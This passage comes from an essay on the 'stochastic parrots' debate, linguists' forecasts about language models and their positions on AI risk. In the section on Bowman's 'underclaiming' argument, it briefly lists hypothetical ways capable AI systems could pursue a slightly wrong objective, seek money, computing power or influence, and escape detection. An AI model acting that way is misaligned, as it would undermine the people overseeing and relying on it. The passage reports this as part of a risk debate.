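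The phrase's meaning loosened as it spread. Critics of the industry used it for AI in general, and enthusiasts quoted it as an example of the critics' blindness. Bender complained that people who identified with the technology had taken it as an insult and then turned it on other people. She said it was "just a description" when applied to a language model, but dehumanising when applied to a person.

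### Can evidence refute it?

In 2026 two of the authors published essays to correct misunderstandings of the phrase. Mitchell's, published in March, is titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The 2021 paper had indeed applied the phrase only to language models, which it defined as systems trained to predict strings. One passage is narrower still, referring to models "used as stochastic parrots" as opposed to models inside a speech recogniser. On that wording, the same model could be a parrot in one use and not in another.

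Bender followed in May with *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in which she argues that the phrase cannot be refuted because it is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. She repeated this in June in an interview with the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" is not an argument, and as a metaphor it can only be apt or misleading. New Savanna's blog post *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023) called it both "rhetorically brilliant" and misleading. A description, however, can be false, and whether the paper's description of language models can be refuted depends on the intended meaning of its terms.

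The case for Bender's reading starts from the definitions. If meaning requires communicative intent, as in the octopus paper, and a language model is by definition a system that trains only on strings, then its output lacks meaning however good it becomes. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that the appearance of the output is no guide to whether it has meaning. A footnote says that to tell communicative intent from a program that engineers have steered towards a topic or style, one should ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Neither a test score nor an inspection of the network's internal numbers could answer that question.

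Other sentences in the paper do make claims about how the systems work. Just before the parrot sentence, the paper says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and argues that it could not be, because nothing in the training data amounts to telling a listener one's thoughts. The Othello experiments count against this inference from the training data to what a network can learn, because a network trained only on lists of moves still tracked the board. A board game is a very small world, so the result does not show that ChatGPT's sentences depend on a model of the real one, but it does show that we cannot rule this out just because a system was trained only on strings.

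The passage on BERT is the plainest evidence against Bender's reading. It says that no actual language understanding is taking place, "as can be shown" by removing the accidental clues from the tests. The paper offers an experimental result as support for its view. If the collapse of BERT's score is evidence that a system lacks understanding, then a system that keeps its score without the clues must count against that view, if only by removing that support.

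In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, Bender herself offers an "alternative hypothesis" to claims that language models reason. Her hypothesis is that the systems model only which word forms are likely to come next, and that the people testing them read the reasoning into the output. She doesn't mention parrots there, but the hypothesis is close to the 2021 sentence.

Critics such as the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning dispute the definition of meaning instead. Manning favours a broader definition, in which a word's meaning depends largely on the contexts where it occurs. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" is false by that definition, since models learn those contexts, but it may still be true under the octopus paper's. Experiments on networks cannot settle which definition is right, although they can show how much a system can do without the kind of meaning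 Bender requires.

In the 2024 interview, Bender gave the phrase a third sense, that the models have no inner life. This is a claim about experience or thought, which the 2021 sentence does not mention, and finding that a language model has an internal model of a game board would not be evidence for or against it. People who say that evidence has refuted the "stochastic parrots" claim and people who say that it couldn't may therefore be talking about different claims.

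The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, went through the passage line by line in October 2026. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) admits that he may not know what a stochastic parrot is supposed to be. He describes his own version as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention and operates without accountability. He answers the obvious objection, that the web is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, by saying that the training text preserves the form of this sharing but not the intent behind it. He grants that a model might have a model of its own closed world. He finds it hardest to accept that generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because companies train their chatbots on human ratings to please an imagined reader.

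Salvaggio's version keeps the part of the paper that the experiments do not affect. A program that tracks a chessboard perfectly is still not accountable for what it writes, and a reader who assumes that someone is accountable can be harmed. Salvaggio drops the claim that nothing in the network corresponds to anything outside the text. This reading is more defensible than either extreme, but it departs from the paper's 2021 wording, which included that claim.

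In *on flocks*, an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he also explains why he was stepping back from using the parrot to describe agentic systems, in which several models pass work to one another and act through other software. He had proposed the name "stochastic flocks" for these systems, and he saw confirmation that it fits in a diagram, posted by an Anthropic vice-president, of how agents work together in the company's programming tool, Claude Code.

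## What linguists predicted and what happened

Whether evidence can refute the phrase "stochastic parrot" depends on how people read it, and the same is true of much else that linguists have said about language models. The claim that no program of this kind can add three and five is a prediction, and a program that adds them would refute it. But the claim that such a program means nothing by its answer can be a matter of definition, in which case no answer could refute it.

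Some claims are hard to sort. Chomsky's 1957 claim about *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* and its reversal reads as a prediction, and Pereira's model contradicted it. On the milder reading that Hao prefers, no model could have refuted it, because any model that can judge new sentences generalizes in some way. Judging forecasts by their original wording is fairer, since a later explanation can defend almost any forecast.

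### Bears, sticks and sums

Bender and Koller's octopus paper of 2020 ends with two small experiments on GPT-2. To see how the octopus might answer a person in danger, they gave the program a scene in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks a survivalist what to do. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, Robinson should put the sticks over his head, and then his heart will stop. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, he advised hugging the bear and dying. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but not what the words mean.

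The other prompt was *Three plus five equals*. Of GPT-2's five continuations, four gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

That prediction failed two months before they presented the paper, when OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model by their definition, and in OpenAI's tests it got every two-digit addition right after seeing some worked examples. Arithmetic was an unlucky choice in theory too, because the ideal learner that Merrill's team imagined always succeeds on languages of that kind. Bender and Koller had said that no such system could finish the sentence, though they could still say that GPT-3 doesn't know what eight is.

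The bear example is harder to judge as a prediction. Today's chat assistants give sensible advice about bears, but they are not pure language models, and Bender and Koller did not rest their argument on this test. Their experiment still accurately shows what GPT-2 could do.

### The *New York Times* essay

On 8 March 2023 Chomsky published an essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, with Ian Roberts, another linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed artificial intelligence at a technology company. They granted that programs like ChatGPT could help with computer programming or find rhymes for light verse, but they thought the programs had "ineradicable defects" and gave examples.

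*The apple falls* is a description, and *The apple will fall if I open my hand* is a prediction. *The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity* is an explanation, because it covers what would have happened if things had been different. Chomsky and his co-authors thought machine learning can only describe and predict, and "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws". As a claim about what chatbots write, this was already false, since ChatGPT would readily explain why apples fall. They could answer that it was repeating an explanation it had read. But they proposed no test to distinguish positing a law from repeating one, so nothing ChatGPT wrote about apples could have changed their minds.

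Their example from grammar was easier to test. In *John is too stubborn to talk to Bill*, John is the one who would be talking. Without *Bill*, the sentence means that other people can't talk to John. Because *John ate* means that John ate something or other, a learner reasoning by analogy might wrongly take *John is too stubborn to talk to* to mean that he won't talk to someone or other. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the programs "may well" make this mistake because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax".

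The essay does not report any test of the sentence on ChatGPT. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, tried it within days and wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT seemed to decide correctly from context whether the words were a whole sentence or a fragment. His test was informal and did not check for exactly the mistake described in the essay. But the exact test would have taken a minute, and current assistants paraphrase the sentence correctly.

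Watumull did test ChatGPT on ethics, asking whether it would be moral to alter Mars so that people could live there. ChatGPT set out arguments on both sides and, when he pressed it, replied that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull compared this to the banality of evil, but they had mistaken a company's decision for a defect of the technology. Aaronson pointed out that OpenAI had trained the program not to take sides because it was a consumer product, and that the same critics would have complained more loudly if it had taken sides.

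They also claimed that the programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", which later experiments have neither confirmed nor clearly refuted. Some linguists disliked the essay as much as Aaronson did. He quotes Christopher Manning, who wrote that, as a professor of linguistics, he found it "a little sad" to see a former innovator trying to block new approaches. Aaronson was also surprised that many experts who were critical of language models would not defend the essay.

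### Models as linguists

The essay was close to the truth about syntax when it appeared. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested a version of GPT-4 from six days after the essay, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. They wrote 90 new sentences and invented 30 miniature languages of 40 words each, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the results.

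| Task | o1 | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each reading of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a tree for a phrase nested in another of the same kind | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a tree that shows where a moved word came from | 93% | 27% |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

One of the ambiguous sentences was *Eliza wanted her cast out*, which can mean that Eliza wants to be rid of a plaster cast or that she wants some woman expelled. Only o1 drew acceptable trees for both meanings. In one invented language, with words like *affo* and *uvvilis*, it worked out that consonants such as *f* and *v* become long between vowels. Asked to add a layer to *The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented*, it produced *The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented*,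 which is correct, though hardly anyone can follow it.

OpenAI released this version of o1 in September 2024, so "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" was a fair description for about eighteen months. The models did learn the notation, and much of the theory, from what linguists had written.

The International Linguistics Olympiad is a better test of whether a model can work out a grammar for itself. Secondary-school students get a few examples from a language they have probably never seen, deduce its rules and use them to translate. In 2025, after AI systems had succeeded at the mathematics and programming olympiads, yongzx (2025) reported in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* that GPT-5 Pro could not. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems of the 2026 contest before anyone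 outside the jury had seen them. One problem was about colour words in Yélî Dnye and another was about verbs in Komnzo, both languages of Papua New Guinea. Members of the official jury marked the answers by the same rules as the students' papers, without knowing which model had written them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned a gold-medal score and would have come fourth at the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where 14 of the 255 contestants won gold (International Linguistics Olympiad, *Bucharest 2026*, 2026). Sánchez and colleagues found that the top models may have known something about a few of the languages, but that this did not help them much. They also ran an open competition limited to small models that could finish in half an hour on one graphics chip. The two entries that the jury marked scored like the bottom 5% of students.

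*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists and literary scholars. It found that gains on particular tasks did not reliably carry over to other kinds of linguistic analysis.

Some formal linguists now use models as assistants in building theories, including Emmanuel Chemla, a co-author of several of the critical studies of what networks can learn. In *Co-Linguistics* (2026), Chemla, Spector and colleagues describe a problem about pronouns. People say *There is a bathroom and it is upstairs*, but not *It is upstairs and there is a bathroom* if *it* refers to the bathroom. With *or*, the pronoun can come first: *Either it is upstairs, or there isn't a bathroom*. Spector's theory let pronouns depend only on something to their left, and it had been difficult to fix without spoiling its other predictions. He used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to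 find a version that covers the *or* sentences and seems no more complicated.

Chemla and colleagues also asked Claude to check some of Schlenker's hand-proved results about five theories of presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. For example, *Ann stopped smoking* presupposes that she used to smoke. Claude checked and corrected the results and proposed new ones, using Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Chemla and colleagues call their results provisional, because a linguist still has to make sure that the formal version matches the original theory. They also think that people must supply the judgements about crucial sentences, which tend to be stranger than anything in a model's training text. Still, Codex could not have repeated the new theory of pronouns from a textbook. In 2023, such repetition was the obvious way to explain away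 what ChatGPT said about apples.

### "Just by chance"

On 12 November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, Bender gave a lecture at Harvey Mudd College titled *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, an article in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a model a question to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

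Taken literally, this is a prediction about accuracy, and it is wrong. If a puzzle asks for ten foreign words to be matched with ten translations, a random guess gets them all right once in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 attempts on average, so nobody wins a linguistics medal by guessing.

She may have meant that the program does not aim at the truth. It produces a probable continuation, which is true if training has made true continuations probable, and the reader gets no sign of which ones are false. That is a reasonable warning. She added that a reader cannot tell where a model's words came from, whereas a search engine points to its sources. But "by chance" is the wrong description of how a model gets things right, because a thermometer doesn't aim at the truth either, and its readings are not right by chance.

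At the Computer History Museum debate in March 2025, Bender said that a test with text as input and output may look like a test of reasoning but only measures how closely the system models its training data. The 2026 Olympiad problems were not in any model's training data. If "modelling the training data" also covers solving new problems about unfamiliar languages, the phrase no longer rules anything out.

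A commenter on Aaronson's blog similarly defended the *New York Times* essay by arguing that it was about what ChatGPT is capable of, not about its output. On this view, ChatGPT cannot interpret a sentence and only seems to have done so when it replies. Aaronson answered that, by this standard, language models don't write working code but only seem to. Lupyan makes the point with a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears learn to use fire, since someone could always insist that it isn't real fire.

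### What the critics got right

In May 2019 Bender gave a talk called *English isn't generic for language, despite what NLP papers might lead you to believe*. The claim in its title has held up very well, as the tests in Icelandic and Irish show. Futrell and Mahowald concede that current designs probably favour English and that English models have received more engineering effort.

The critics were also right that the models need far more text than children do, and Kodner's team was right to doubt that companies would try to use less. Piantadosi's hope for training on small amounts of text partly came true with the BabyLM entries. These successful claims were about how much text a model needs and which languages it works well in, and none was that a model could never do something.

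### The score

| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, 1957 | Any statistical model finds the two *green ideas* strings "equally 'remote' from English" | Prediction | Wrong: Pereira's model made one 200,000 times as probable as the other |
| Church, 2011 | The field would return to rules and logic in the 2010s | Prediction | Wrong: it turned to neural networks |
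| Bender, 2019 | "English isn't generic for language" | Prediction | Right: results are weaker in small languages |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | *Three plus five equals* is beyond "any pure LM" | Prediction | Wrong: GPT-3 could add |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system that trains only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning" | Definition | Could not miss, since meaning requires a link to intent |
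| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Language models write "without any reference to meaning" | Definition | Could not miss, for the same reason |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | The programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" | Prediction | Wrong since o1 in 2024 |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | They "may well" misread *John is too stubborn to talk to* | Prediction | Wrong |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | They learn impossible languages "with equal facility" | Prediction | Mixed |
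| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms" | Definition | Could not miss, for want of a test |
| Katzir, 2023 | Telling unlikely from ungrammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models | Prediction | Wrong: GPT-5 writes grammatical nonsense about as well as people |
| Kodner and colleagues, 2023 | Companies have no reason to train on less text | Prediction | Right |
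| Piantadosi, 2023 | Training on small datasets will improve | Prediction | Right for research models |
| Bender, 2024 | Correct output is "just by chance" | Either | Wrong if it is about accuracy; otherwise could not miss |

Of the fourteen claims, six were factual and wrong, three were right, one had a mixed outcome and three were untestable. Bender's 2024 remark was either wrong or untestable, depending on how one reads it. The totals also depend on which claims are included. Most are ones that people argued about, and linguists who made no forecast are not in the table. Even so, four of the six wrong claims were that a whole class of systems was unable to do something.

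### Present limits and permanent ones

Futrell and Mahowald call this kind of mistake the As Good As It Gets Assumption. A critic sees a program fail at a task and concludes that no program of its kind could do it. The conclusion follows only if every such program must share the cause of the failure. Sometimes this has been shown, as in Chomsky's proof that no device with a finite memory can handle unlimited nesting, which still holds. More often nobody has checked whether the cause is shared. Futrell and Mahowald compare using early n-gram models as evidence against modern ones to citing the Wright brothers' first flights as evidence that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

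Their historical example is Pinker and Prince's 1988 attack on a small network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built to learn English past tenses. The network represented a verb as an unordered collection of overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones. If letters stand for sounds and # marks the edge of a word, *banana* becomes #ba, ban, ana, nan and na#. The nonsense word *bananana* yields the same five groups, so a network that records only which groups are present cannot tell the two words apart.

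Pinker and Prince criticized Wickelphones at length, and Futrell and Mahowald agree that the criticism was valid. Wickelphones were one odd choice in one program, and later researchers dropped them, but a reader in 1988 could easily have taken the problem for a basic limit on what neural networks could do with language. Children's mistakes, such as *feeled*, have been a more lasting difficulty.

Enthusiasts have made the same mistake, as Piantadosi did when he built an argument on the weak reasoning of early models. Sánchez's team notes that earlier studies had uniformly found even the best models weak at Olympiad puzzles. Those findings, like yongzx's 2025 result for GPT-5 Pro, remain true of the models tested. They would have been mistaken only as predictions about later models.

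Naming the mistake does not show that any particular limit will disappear. When Futrell and Mahowald call the models' weakness in Icelandic or their need for large amounts of text a present limitation, they are also making a forecast, and it is too early to tell whether it is right.

### What other people expected

The engineers were divided as well. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed the field in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. The 327 respondents had all recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences, and they made up about 5% of the people who qualified. They said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

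| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Respondents knew that they disagreed about whether language models could understand language. In the United States, 61% agreed that text-only models could, compared with 31% in Europe. Overall agreement rose to 67% for models that also had images or other data. Respondents' guess about scaling was the least accurate in the survey. They thought that nearly half their colleagues expected size alone to be enough, when only about one in six did. Those who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

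Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important application, and 51% said the same of strong built-in biases, such as those universal grammar would supply. Bender had argued much the same in a 2018 talk, *Why general purpose NLU needs linguistics*. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents guessed that support for each of these views was 12 to 19 points lower than it was. The answers surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 already owed little to either field.

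Only the forecast about 2030 has a deadline. The leading chat assistants work without hand-built linguistic structure, which is evidence against the half who thought it necessary, but the statement was only about "some" important application and could still come true. The majority who doubted that scaling would be enough were arguably right, because much of the progress since then came from new training methods, such as those behind o1.

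Professional forecasters also underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a group of them to predict scores on a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected. The forecasters had no stake in any theory of grammar, and they missed by more than most of the linguists who gave reasons for doubt, but they had at least given a number and a date.

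Some optimists made more accurate predictions. In July 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an expert cited in the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* thought that AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems. Ten months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a version in Lean.

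Bubeck, who debated Bender in 2025, foresaw that chatbots would make breakthroughs in mathematics, but thought nobody would accept them until people fully understood what the chatbot had found. Computer checking has made that less of an obstacle, because mathematicians can now be confident that a theorem is true before they fully understand why.

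## What linguists concluded about the risks of AI

Linguists who warn about AI have very different views of what the systems can do. Some think that language models don't understand what they write, but that people believe them anyway because the text is fluent. In their view, the harm comes from misuse, bias, polluted information and the power of the companies behind the models. Bender is the best known of this group. Others think the models can already do difficult things or soon will, so people should also prepare for serious accidents and for systems that nobody can control. Samuel Bowman, who trained as a linguist, made this argument to NLP researchers in 2021.

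A person can accept both arguments. Stuart Russell, who called language models "randomized parrots" in an email, is also one of the best-known computer scientists to warn about losing control of AI. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, few expected scaling to be enough, but 36% thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war.

### From "no understanding" to "no danger"

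It is tempting to reason like this:

1. Language models do not understand language.
2. Therefore they cannot do anything dangerous that takes skill.
3. Therefore they pose no large-scale risk.

The move from 1 to 2 is a mistake, because a program can do some kinds of harm just by being good at a task. Suppose someone sets a program to break into a hospital's computers, and it finds a flaw in the software, writes code that exploits it and locks the files. Bender and Koller could still say that the program doesn't understand the word *hospital*, because it has never connected the word to anyone's intentions, but the patients' records would still be locked.

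The reasoning looks sound because "understand" in its everyday sense implies ability. Someone who doesn't understand chemistry probably can't make explosives. In that sense, claim 1 is about what a system can do, and researchers have to test it again for each task and each new model. In Bender and Koller's sense, claim 1 is true of any text-only system by definition, so it doesn't show what the system can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gave the example of a translation program that might consult a detailed model of the world for every sentence. If it had built that model from text alone, it would still have no access to meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

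Inferring 3 from 2 is also a mistake, and the people who warn about overtrust in AI have done the most to show why. A program that rejected benefit claims at random would have no skill, but it could still ruin thousands of people if officials acted on its decisions.

### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, whose authors replied three days later.

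Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They listed three harms that were already happening and that the letter did not address:

- Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build products that profit a few.
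- Synthetic media spread, repeating old prejudices and making information less trustworthy.
- Power concentrates in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

They described the letter's concerns as "hypothetical risks" and attributed them to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

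The four authors wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products write. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had used without permission.

Their reply draws on linguistics once, when it argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust ChatGPT's text and to treat the program as responsible for it. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They are right about who should be held responsible, but someone still has to make the systems safe. They did not deny that future systems could be dangerous. They called the danger hypothetical, which it largely was in 2023, and said that discussing it distracted people from present harms.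 They offered no evidence for this last claim, which is about politics.

### *The AI Con*

Bender developed the argument in *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at the institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. The book opens with a forum on AI that the American senator Chuck Schumer held in late 2023. Schumer asked everyone there, including Russell and Bengio, for their p(doom), the probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe for humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

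Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "the wrong metric" and talk of it "a ruse" that keeps people too awed by imaginary scenarios to notice daily harm. They point instead to actual harms. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a program had matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft by someone else. Three years later, the same kind of error led police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people known to have been misidentified in this way. Teenagers use apps that "undress" their classmates in photographs. In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called "The Gospel" to choose bombing targets much faster, and the possible targets included residential blocks where a single member of Hamas might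 live.

None of these systems is primarily a language model, so the argument about form and meaning doesn't apply to them directly. Bender and Hanna connect the argument to these systems through marketing. People can hardly help imagining a mind behind fluent text, and companies sell both chatbots and face-matching software as "AI", so the chatbot's apparent intelligence makes the other software seem more trustworthy.

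The Gospel also supports the argument from capability. Bender and Hanna rightly treat the system as dangerous because it could produce targets quickly, without asking whether it understands anything.

They fairly point out that if experts' estimates of p(doom) range from 0 to 90%, nobody has a reliable way to measure it. But this is a reason for uncertainty, and they write as if the probability were known to be negligible.

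Walters (2025), reviewing the book in *The ouroboros of hype*, quotes its complaint that people who claim to worry about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, yet the result has been a rush to build ever-larger models. This is a good objection to a company that warns of catastrophe while building such models, but a weaker one to the signatories of the pause letter, who had asked companies to stop.

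In an interview with the broadcaster KQED, Bender and Hanna argued that AI's boosters and its "doomers" both exaggerate what the technology can do. They still held this view in May 2026, when they released a podcast episode, "Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole", mocking a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI.

Bender's strongest argument is about responsibility. Her encyclopedia article discusses Diella, a chatbot that the Albanian government had set up to help citizens use public services. In September 2025 the prime minister announced that Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender reasons that a machine can make these decisions if they follow fixed rules, but that if they need judgement, which she thinks far more likely, the people elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty.

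Her linguistics matters most here. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she gave the example of someone who is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. If the answer is *yes*, they conclude that the other speaker recommends the umbrella, but that speaker can fairly object, "I didn't say that." In conversation, people keep track of what each of them has committed to. When a chatbot answers *yes*, it is unclear who, if anyone, has committed to that answer, unless a company or an official agrees to stand behind it. This worry applies even to accurate chatbots, because a minister can use an accurate program to avoid responsibility as easily as an inaccurate one.

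### Bowman on underclaiming

Bowman was worried about a different kind of misinformation, which he called "underclaiming." He argued that researchers had become so wary of hype that they were making false claims about how little the models could do, and he showed how this happened.

In a well-known 2017 study of reading comprehension, Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added misleading material to test passages, which fooled the programs but not people. The best program's score fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test and to 50 on another. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the same two versions, roughly halving the error rate. Yet in 2020 the computational linguist Tal Linzen, whose grammar tests had done much to show what neural networks could learn, cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

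Some of the delay came from the pace of research. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing models like BERT from a 2021 conference. None of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, which dated from 2018. Anyone who read the recent literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On a test that required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could usually have studied with the same methods, got 96% right.

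Other papers misused Bender and Koller's argument. One pair of researchers cited it as proof that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, then proposed a better way to train a language model on form alone. If the argument is correct, no such improvement could help the model learn meaning. They treated a claim about the definition of meaning as if it were a fault in current software.

Bowman also objected to tests made up of questions that a particular system gets wrong. That system must score zero on such a test, however good it is, and similar systems will do badly too. He criticised the "stochastic parrots" paper for relying on a related method, in which researchers use weak models to filter the questions. He argued that filtering can distort scores by any amount, so the low scores the paper cited are weak evidence of a system's actual ability.

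He thought underclaiming did two kinds of damage. It weakens criticism of present harms, because an employer who sees every day that a program sorts job applications efficiently has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work. The employer may then ignore the same researchers when they say, correctly, that it discriminates against women. It also leaves people unprepared for more capable systems. Bowman listed several reasons for concern about these:

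- The organisations that build them could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account.
- The systems could pursue a slightly wrong objective, or apply the right one badly in a new situation.
- Almost any objective could give a capable system a reason to acquire money, computing power or influence.
- Nobody can read a neural network well enough to be sure of spotting these problems in advance.

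He called none of these arguments conclusive. The first is close to the third harm listed in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", so those who argue from AI's capabilities and those who argue from people's overtrust in it share at least one fear.

Bowman acknowledged that some claims about AI were hype, such as the exaggerated claim that machine translation had reached human quality. He proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it. He modelled this rule on Bender's own advice that researchers should always name the language they study.

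The rule would have prevented much confusion earlier in this dispute. Bowman's examples show that researchers cited outdated failures as current. He offered less evidence that this underclaiming causes damage. He described no company that had ignored a warning because of it, so that part of his case was a prediction.

Bender has since criticised Bowman, who had by then joined Anthropic, in a footnote to the encyclopedia article. She cites him as a promoter of language models who describes the source of their abilities as mysterious. She finds such talk "quite suspect", because researchers infer the abilities from scores on particular tests and have no theory of how the system gets the answers right. Bowman's job does give him a stake, and test scores can mislead. But anyone protecting a computer network needs to know that a program can break in, even if nobody has yet explained how it does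 so.

### The bomb in the title

The risks came up again in 2026, partly because Futrell and Mahowald had jokingly named their article after Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*. Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley pointed out in their commentary that the film's Major Kong waves his cowboy hat as he rides a nuclear bomb to his death. They feared that linguists were embracing the technology in the same spirit.

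Linguists were mainly concerned about AI's effect on science. Thousands of papers from 2021 to 2023 had relied on one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. OpenAI withdrew it in late 2023, so nobody could repeat the experiments. One affected research team had announced that large language models were better than linguists, and then had to report that the replacement model was worse at complex tasks. Dingemanse and Cuskley also objected to the energy the models consume, the secrecy about their training text and the "fallout of synthetic text". They wanted researchers to choose their tools according to values such as honesty, transparency and independence from commercial interests.

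Alayo Tripp, a linguist at the University of Florida, accused Futrell and Mahowald of "crackpot realism", the sociologist C. Wright Mills's phrase for presenting the concerns of a powerful elite as realistic. Tripp objected that they had invoked a dangerous technology in their title without analysing the danger. Tripp was concerned about speakers of minority languages and dialects, and users of sign languages, many of whom language technology already serves badly. Tripp argued that linguists make this exclusion look scientific when they treat models of standard written English as a source of insight into all human language.

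In the last section of their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accepted more of this than their title had suggested. They called the comparison with the bomb apt and said that making the AI age "go well" would take a great deal of research and effort, as avoiding catastrophe in the atomic age had. They separated this from their optimism about what linguists can learn. On reproducibility, they answered that nonprofit organisations have released models such as Pythia and OLMo along with full details of their training, so researchers need not depend on what a company chooses to sell. They also thought linguists' methods for working out what a network has learned could help make AI safer.

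This addresses Dingemanse and Cuskley's concerns better than Tripp's. An open model of English still leaves out the speakers Tripp worries about, and Futrell and Mahowald could only agree that future models should include them.

### The warnings and the record

The linguists who warned that people would trust language models too much were right about energy. The "stochastic parrots" paper compared the energy used to train BERT to that of a single flight across America. By 2024, the world was supplying data centres with 460 terawatt-hours of electricity a year for AI and all other uses, according to an International Energy Agency figure that Bender cites. The agency's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, projected that this would roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the small models linguists train account for almost none of this electricity.

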